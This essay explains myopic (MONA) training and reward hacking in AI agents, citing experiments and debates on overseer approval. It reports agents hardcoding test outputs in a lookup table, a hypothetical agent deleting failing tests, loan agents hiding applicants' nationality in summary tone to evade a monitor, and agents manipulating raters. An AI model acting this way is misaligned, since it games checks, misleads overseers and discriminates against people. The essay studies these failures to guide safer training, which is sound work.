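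If the overseer has no preference, one-step training neither encourages nor discourages the preparation. Filan pointed out that this could have happened in the programming task, because trivial tests are just as correct as varied ones. Lindner replied that the model wouldn't tend to write trivial tests at first, and that the language model scoring the tests probably gave slightly higher scores to more comprehensive ones, although its instructions mentioned only correctness. The researchers had not run a version that rewarded correctness alone. Both training methods used the same scorer, so the difference between them is still evidence in MONA's favor. But MONA's good result may have depended partly on the model's initial tendency to avoid trivial tests and on the higher scores for comprehensive ones.

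The reply is also about what training reinforces, but a single accident can do harm even if the agent never learns from it. If one run in a million goes wrong and a system completes ten million runs a day, about ten runs go wrong each day. That may be acceptable when the result is a badly written report, but not when it is a deleted backup.

### Exploits in long coding tasks

In Camera Dropbox, exploiting the camera takes longer than doing the task, which is why a bare window of five to eight steps works. Software tasks may not have this property. Some evidence comes from *SWE-Marathon* (2026), a set of very long programming tasks. Several attempted exploits took more than 30 or 40 steps, but the attempts used only 5% to 45% as many tokens as honest work on the same tasks.

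If exploits take fewer steps than honest work, a window long enough to include the reward for honest work will usually be long enough for the exploit too. No intermediate length is then safe without approval, and the trainers have to rely on the overseer's ratings to keep the window short. The evidence that exploits take fewer steps is limited, because it counts tokens rather than steps and comes from failed attempts. Agents tried to exploit the scoring in 15 of the 20 tasks that the researchers audited, but no run earned any reward that way.

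*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) measured how far scores on visible tests overstate the quality of a program. The researchers gave coding agents 30 tasks, ranging from a program that reads a data format (about 1,500 lines in the reference solution) to an operating-system kernel (about 110,000 lines). The agents could see tests that checked each feature separately. Hidden tests checked whether the features worked together, as the written specification required. The researchers call the difference between the two pass rates the reward-hacking gap.

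The agents passed nearly all the visible tests, but the gap was larger on larger tasks. The 90th-percentile gap rose by about 27 percentage points for every tenfold increase in code size, or about 50 points over the full range of tasks. The largest gap was 21 points in tasks under 10,000 lines and 100 points in tasks over 25,000 lines. Code size explains only part of the variation in the gap (R² = 0.21). More capable models had smaller gaps, but even the strongest model had one.

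Deliberate exploits were rare and did not cause most of these gaps. In a typical case, an agent building a database wrote separate code for combining tables and for grouping rows. The code passed every visible test but only 35% of the hidden ones, because the grouping code couldn't use the combined tables. The agent may have been unable to design a system whose parts worked together. Adding visible tests for combined features shrank the gap for the database task from 35 to 9 points, but the gap for a C compiler grew by 25 points.

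The clearest exploit also involved the compiler. One agent calculated the expected outputs of the visible test programs in advance and stored them in a 2,900-line table. It passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. Earlier in the same run, the agent had written a real compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. The search program chose the table because it had the higher visible score. Zhao and colleagues found that searching for more steps didn't reliably close the gap between visible and hidden scores, and in several settings the worst cases got worse.

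The study varied the size of the task and, separately, the number of search steps, but not the training window N, because the researchers did no training of their own. The results therefore don't measure the effect of a longer window. A larger task also has more features that have to work together, which could widen the gap even for an agent trained one step at a time. To measure the effect of the window, trainers would have to train agents with different values of N on the same tasks and compare their visible and hidden scores.

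## Where the overseer's judgment comes from

With a one-step window, the overseer's ratings are the agent's only training signal about the future. Control engineers can reliably get such ratings by simulating what happens next. In training, the same method can bring back the exploits that a short window should prevent.

### Rollouts in control and in training

A rollout starts from a state, follows a fixed rule and adds up the costs. In the runaway system, the crude rule of pushing by −2x gives a terminal cost of 41x². A terminal cost computed this way meets the decrease condition exactly, as the value of an expert's policy did earlier. The engineer needs only an accurate model and a rule that works, and doesn't have to estimate future costs by intuition.

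Trainers could do the same. The agent takes one action, a frozen model (one that training no longer changes) finishes the task, and the reward the frozen model earns serves as the approval for the agent's action. The agent gets no credit for its own later actions, so the window still has one step. The agent should earn at least as much measured reward as the frozen model, by the theorem about improving on an expert. But if the agent can earn more by getting the frozen model to do something unwanted, this method rewards that too.

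### The loan experiment

Farquhar and colleagues tested this with made-up applications for a $5,000 loan. Each application lists the applicant's nationality, gender, age, income, expenses, occupation and education. The agent, again a Gemini 1.5 Flash model, first summarizes the facts that matter for the decision. In the second step it sees only its summary and answers "accept" or "reject". Its reward is 1 if the answer matches the label in the data and −1 otherwise.

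The researchers chose the labels so that an agent would get more reward by discriminating. They marked applicants whose income exceeded their expenses as "accept" and the rest as "reject", then flipped a random 30% of the labels. They then made everyone labeled "accept" Welsh and everyone labeled "reject" English. Cash flow therefore predicts the label 70% of the time, and nationality 100% of the time. An agent that ignores nationality can get an average reward of at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4, while one that uses it can get 1.

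A frozen language model monitors the summary and subtracts up to 1 if it mentions or hints at nationality. Agents learned to avoid this penalty under both outcome-based training and MONA, and it stayed below 0.002. Over five random seeds, the MONA agents earned roughly 0.4 for their decisions. The agents trained on outcomes earned more, which was impossible without using nationality.

To confirm this, the researchers changed the nationality in each application and left everything else, including the label, the same. Reward fell sharply for the agents trained on outcomes but hardly changed for the MONA agents.

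The agents trained on outcomes had hidden the applicant's nationality in the tone of the summary. In one application, a 38-year-old teacher earned $61,468 a year and spent $61,113. The agent described a very low debt-to-income ratio when the teacher was Welsh, but warned that she had very little disposable income when she was English. In other cases, the agent made an application look weak by pointing out missing information, such as a credit history.

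An agent that loses reward for visible misbehavior can learn to conceal it, for example through steganography, which is hiding a message in ordinary text. Farquhar and colleagues compare training against a weak monitor to breeding resistant bacteria with a weak antibiotic. But steganography can also arise without this pressure. In one experiment they accidentally reversed the sign of the penalty, so that mentioning nationality earned a reward, and the agent still hid it in the summary's tone. They think the model already tended not to mention nationality before this training. In this task, then, crediting the summary with the reward for the decision was enough to produce the hidden message. Lindner posted an update on steganography without such pressure in April 2025, three months after announcing MONA.

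### When a frozen model makes the decision

The researchers then kept the one-step window but changed the source of approval. A frozen model read the summary and made the loan decision, and the reward for that decision replaced the language model's rating as the approval. The agent again learned to express nationality through tone. The frozen model had not been trained to read this signal, but it responded to positive and negative summaries as most readers would.

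Suppose the frozen model matches the label 70% of the time after a neutral summary and 85% of the time after a slanted one. The average approval is 0.4 for neutral summaries and 0.7 for slanted ones, so even an agent that looks only one step ahead learns to slant its summaries. An overseer who reads the summary and judges whether it is fair and useful has no reason to prefer the slanted one.

A further test shows which part of the exploit a rollout leaves in place. Farquhar and colleagues gave the agents' summaries to a frozen model and compared its reward with the agents' own. Early in outcome-based training the difference was small, so the tone worked on a reader that hadn't been trained to respond to it. By the end, the frozen model earned about half as much as the agents, which had learned to write signals they could read better than the frozen model could.

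If a frozen model does the rollout, the agent never reads its own summary, so it has no incentive to develop a private code. It still has an incentive to influence the frozen model in ways that already work on it.

The MONA agents also earned about twice as much as the frozen model, but they did so harmlessly, by writing neutral summaries and learning to make good decisions from them. A large gap between the agent and a frozen model is therefore not evidence of a hidden code by itself. The change of nationality is needed to tell the two cases apart.

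### Which parts of the future the agent gains by controlling

Farquhar and colleagues explain MONA's effect with a causal influence diagram. Arrows lead from the agent's action to everything it affects, and some of the points are utilities, the quantities that training maximizes. An agent has a control incentive on something if it could get more utility by controlling that thing directly. Tom Everitt and others showed earlier that an agent can have such an incentive only on things that lie on a path of arrows from its action to a utility.

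Theorem 3.1 applies this rule to both kinds of training. In outcome-based training, every later reward is a utility and all the later states lie on paths to those rewards, so the agent can have a control incentive on the whole future of the episode. Under MONA, the only utilities are the immediate reward and the approval, so the agent can have a control incentive on those two and on the state its action produces, but not on later states or rewards.

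The proof requires that there be no arrow from later events to the approval, and a rollout adds one. In the loan task, the summary affects the frozen model's decision, the decision affects its reward, and that reward is the approval. The decision now lies on a path to a utility, so the agent can gain by controlling it, even though the window has only one step. If the rollout runs in a simulator, the incentive is to control the simulated future rather than the real one.

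The same reasoning extends to a window of N steps, although Farquhar and colleagues don't state this extension. The utilities are now the N rewards in the window and the overseer's rating of the final state s_N. Paths lead from the first action through s₁, s₂, …, s_N to these utilities, so the agent can have a control incentive on all N states, the rewards in the window, the final rating and its own next N − 1 actions. It has none on anything later, provided the rating doesn't depend on what happens after s_N. With N = 1 this is Theorem 3.1, and with a window as long as the episode it describes outcome-based training.

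Even when the original theorem holds, the agent has an incentive to influence the approval itself, for example by making a human rater believe that an action will turn out well. A longer window gives the agent more steps to do this.

### Judging an action and judging its result

Suppose some of a coding agent's tests fail and it proposes to delete them. An overseer who reads the command before it runs will probably reject it, but one who looks only at the resulting project will see that every test passes.

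A control engineer can usually rate a state without knowing how the system reached it, because a house at 19 °C needs the same heating however it got there. An agent's overseer often needs to know how the agent reached the state, because the agent may have changed the evidence the overseer uses to judge it.

The overseer can judge an action before the agent carries it out if the window is one step long. With a longer window of N steps, the terminal value is that of the state N steps ahead, which the overseer must either predict or wait to see. An overseer who waits sees N steps of consequences that the agent could have arranged, and training gives the agent credit for arranging them.

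For example, suppose hiding a fault raises the overseer's rating of the project from 0.6 to 0.9 but takes four steps, each with a penalty of 0.05. With N = 4, the agent gains 0.3 and loses 0.2, so training reinforces hiding the fault. With N = 1, the overseer has to approve each step separately, and the first three steps get no credit for the higher rating at the end. The agent's earlier actions still affect what the overseer sees at each step.

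Trainers could instead ask the overseer to approve an N-step plan before the agent carries out all of it. This turns N steps into one larger step. Farquhar and colleagues advise making steps no larger than the overseer can evaluate accurately, so the method works only for plans the overseer can check in full.

They also consider letting the agent explain its action before the overseer rates it. This doesn't lengthen the window, but it can make single-step reward hacking more likely, because the agent can learn to write persuasive explanations.

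### Six ways to construct approval

Farquhar and colleagues describe six ways to produce approval, roughly in order from safest to least safe. Each corresponds to a different terminal cost.

| How the overseer arrives at the approval | Equivalent terminal cost |
|---|---|
| Predicts how they would finish the task themselves | Estimated cost of following a known backup rule |
| Predicts how useful the action will be if the agent continues | Estimated cost-to-go under the agent's policy |
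| Asks a stronger predictor, such as a prediction market | Either of these estimates, with a smaller error |
| Finishes the task themselves, in a simulator or in reality | Cost of a rollout with the backup rule |
| Has the agent finish the task in a simulator | Cost of a rollout with the agent's policy |
| Has the agent finish the real task and uses the rewards it earns | Actual remaining cost of the episode |

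The methods lower in the table often appeal to control engineers because they replace guesses with calculations or measurements. But they are more dangerous for an overseer who distrusts the measured reward, because they bring the approval closer to the exact value of that reward. If the reward is wrong, an exact terminal value brings back the exploit, as in the programming task.

The first two methods are predictions, and the researchers used the second in their main language-model experiments. The overseer doesn't see what the agent does next, so it approves an action only if it can understand why the action should help.

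A prediction market involves no rollout, but it can still let an exploit through. In the loan task, traders might notice that a summary hints at nationality and correctly predict a high reward. The overseer would then approve the summary without knowing why the traders liked it. This can happen when traders bet on the measured reward, because they profit from finding exploits. They could bet on the intended result instead, but then someone would have to determine later whether the decision was fair.

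If overseers finish the task themselves, the agent benefits from an exploit only if they might complete it. They would almost never write a program that always answers "yes", so the agent would gain little from writing trivial tests. But they might well reject an applicant after reading a gloomy summary, without noticing that the tone depended on nationality. The loan experiment with a frozen model shows this kind of failure.

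When the agent finishes the task in a perfect simulator, its incentives are similar to those in outcome-based training. An imperfect simulator offers some protection, because the agent can't learn to exploit parts of the real world that the simulator leaves out. Ordinary reinforcement learning in the simulator would offer the same protection. The last method recreates outcome-based training, whatever the nominal length of the window.

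Farquhar and colleagues also exclude several published methods that generate step-by-step feedback automatically. One of these, Math-Shepherd, scores a step in a mathematical solution using rollouts, in which a language model completes the solution many times from that step. The score is how often the completions reach the right answer. This is reasonable when the answer key is reliable and the only way to match it is to do the mathematics, but riskier when a misleading step can also lead to a high score.

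### Learned approval in Camera Dropbox

The researchers left it to others to test how safety changes across these six methods. Heath made a start in 2026 with Camera Dropbox, using five kinds of approval:

- exact approval
- exact approval with added noise
- deliberately misspecified approval
- approval from a learned classifier, which predicts how an episode will turn out
- approval from a learned classifier whose probabilities he had calibrated, meaning adjusted to match observed frequencies

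He used windows of one and four steps and trained each agent for at most 3,072 steps. None of the agents with learned approval showed strong reward hacking. The best of them had a one-step window, 1,536 training steps and a calibrated classifier trained on 512 examples. It never exploited the camera, but its rate of intended behavior was 11.9%, compared with 99.9% for exact approval.

The absence of exploitation may show only that the agent had learned very little. An agent that usually fails to get even one box into the hole will rarely block the camera and score twice, whatever its incentives.

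The best agent's average intended return of −0.363 supports this reading. If its failed episodes lasted the full 50 steps, the penalty of 0.01 per step gave each a return of −0.50, so its successful episodes must have averaged about 0.65. That means they took about 35 steps. The shortest proper route in the earlier example took five, so the agent may often have pushed a box into the hole while wandering around.

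Heath himself asks whether MONA constrained the agent or whether the approval was too weak to train any coherent behavior. He also notes that most configurations had only one run and that the classifiers were very simple. It would help to compare the agent with an untrained one, to show whether 11.9% reflects any learning, and with agents given outcome-based training for the same number of steps. If the outcome-trained agents never exploited the camera either, we could conclude nothing from the result about the safety of learned approval.

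The learned classifiers were also trained on examples that somebody had correctly labeled as intended behavior or hacking, an advantage that an overseer who can't recognize the hack wouldn't have. A classifier trained to predict measured reward would be a harder test, because it could learn that blocking the camera leads to a high score and approve of it. Heath lists approval from rollouts, by the overseer or the agent, as future work, so his pilot doesn't test the methods that the loan experiment makes most doubtful.

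### Approval-directed agents

Farquhar and colleagues credit Paul Christiano's 2014 proposal for approval-directed agents with a similar aim. Such an agent estimates how highly an overseer who had thought at length would rate each action, then takes the action with the highest expected rating. It does not choose actions by their expected contribution to a goal of its own.

Christiano argued that this approach fails less severely than giving an agent a goal. An overseer who rates actions carelessly gets an agent that works carelessly. An agent with a slightly wrong goal may have a reason to hide the error from designers who would correct it, whereas an approval-directed agent hides an error only if the overseer approves of actions that hide it. However, the agent acts well only when both it and the overseer can see that an action is good. Christiano therefore wanted to improve overseers and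 agents together, starting with simple ones, so that no overseer would have to judge an agent far more capable than themselves.

He also showed that overseers can give harmful ratings even if they always know which action is best. Suppose an agent thinks there is a 1% chance that a bridge will collapse, and the overseer knows whether it will. If the overseer rates the best action 1 and all others 0, crossing has an expected rating of 0.99 and a detour has 0.01, so the agent crosses. A collapse and an unnecessary detour both get 0, although a collapse is much worse. If the overseer instead rates the detour 0.995 whether or not the bridge will collapse, the agent takes the detour. When the agent knows less than the overseer, the ratings have to show how much better one action is than another, as a terminal value does.

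### Does the short window add anything?

In 2020, Richard Ngo argued that training with a one-step window has a major drawback and no clear safety benefit. The drawback is that the overseer has to predict consequences instead of observing them. If an agent sends an email, an overseer with a one-step window has to judge the email immediately, while in outcome-based training the judgment can wait for the reply. A simple win-or-lose reward was enough to train AlphaGo, whereas approving each move would have required people who already understood why its moves were good.

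He also argued that the safety benefit comes from the ratings rather than the window. Let M(s, a) be the overseer's total rating of action a in state s, including the immediate reward. Trainers can convert it into a reward for outcome-based training:

R(s, a) = M(s, a) − γ max over a′ of M(s′, a′)

By the Bellman equation, M is then the optimal long-term value of each action under R. An agent that optimizes R over the whole episode therefore makes the same choices as a one-step agent that optimizes M.

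In the test-writing example, suppose again that both sets of tests earn 0.9 immediately, and the overseer values the state after varied tests at 0.6 and the state after trivial tests at 0.1. The total ratings are 1.5 and 1.0. At the second step, the best available code earns 0.6 after varied tests and 1 after trivial ones. Without a discount, the converted reward for the first step is 1.5 − 0.6 = 0.9 for varied tests and 1.0 − 1 = 0 for trivial ones. Over the whole episode, varied tests still earn 1.5 and trivial tests earn 1.0. The agent chooses varied tests even with a full-length window, because the conversion deducts in advance what the exploit will earn.

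Ngo is right that a long window is harmless with this reward, but the trainers have to know the highest rating available in the next state, including what the exploit will earn. If they don't realize that lazy code can pass every trivial test, and so estimate the best score at 0.4, they deduct only 0.4. Trivial tests then earn 0.6 + 1 = 1.6 in total, and the agent chooses them. One-step training doesn't use this estimate, so the short window still protects against an exploit the trainers haven't thought of, as long as the overseer prefers varied tests for other reasons.

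Ngo accepted that the equivalence fails if the agent can tamper with its feedback. An agent with a long window then has a reason to seek out states where it can raise its ratings, while a one-step agent does not. He doubted this would matter much, because he thought an agent was unlikely to discover tampering by accident and would need to intend it already.

He was more worried about manipulation. Suppose an agent writes a novel one paragraph at a time, and its plan for the book includes propaganda. To judge the first paragraph, the overseer has to predict the rest of the book. An accurate prediction includes the propaganda, which may then influence the overseer's rating. Ngo thought that predictions good enough to train a competitive agent would usually be good enough to manipulate the overseer too. In terms of the table of six methods, a very detailed prediction starts to behave like a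 rollout. An overseer could reduce this risk by predicting only the general course of the book, but would then be less able to recognize a brilliant first paragraph.

Rohin Shah, later the senior author of the MONA paper, replied that small errors in a reward can encourage catastrophic behavior, while small errors in approval probably won't. An overseer who sees an agent trying to seize power to collect more berries will disapprove, even if a simple reward for berries would encourage it. Ngo answered that an overseer who noticed this behavior could also penalize it through an ordinary reward. Shah also expected that overseers, with help from other AI systems, would be more capable than the agents they trained, so they would not always have to judge actions by predicting their outcomes. How much the short window hurts performance depends largely on whether overseers can judge actions without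 such predictions.

They agreed that one-step training doesn't necessarily produce an agent that thinks only one step ahead. If approval depends on long-term usefulness, an agent may learn to plan far ahead in order to predict what the overseer will approve. Farquhar and colleagues cite Ngo for the related risk that a model with a "character" of its own might pursue exploits that its training never encouraged.

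Shah also suggested that overseers could watch a whole episode and then approve or disapprove of each action. Ngo replied that if the agent's actions misled the overseer about the final state, the overseer would approve of all the actions that led there, just as outcome-based training would reinforce them. The MONA paper is closer to Ngo's view, since its method doesn't allow approval to depend on what the agent's action led to.

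The experiments support part of each position. In the loan task, outcome-based training and MONA used the same ratings, but only outcome-based training, which had the longer window, led to hidden messages. This counts against the view that the ratings alone make training safe. But hidden messages returned when the window stayed at one step and the approval came from a rollout, so a short window alone doesn't make training safe either.

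These experiments don't test Ngo's equivalence directly, because the agents trained on outcomes received the original scores instead of the converted reward. Trainers could test it in the programming task by training one group on the overseer's ratings with N = 1 and another on the converted reward over both steps. They would have to estimate the best possible second-step score without using knowledge of the exploit. If the second group still wrote varied tests, the case for the short window would be much weaker.
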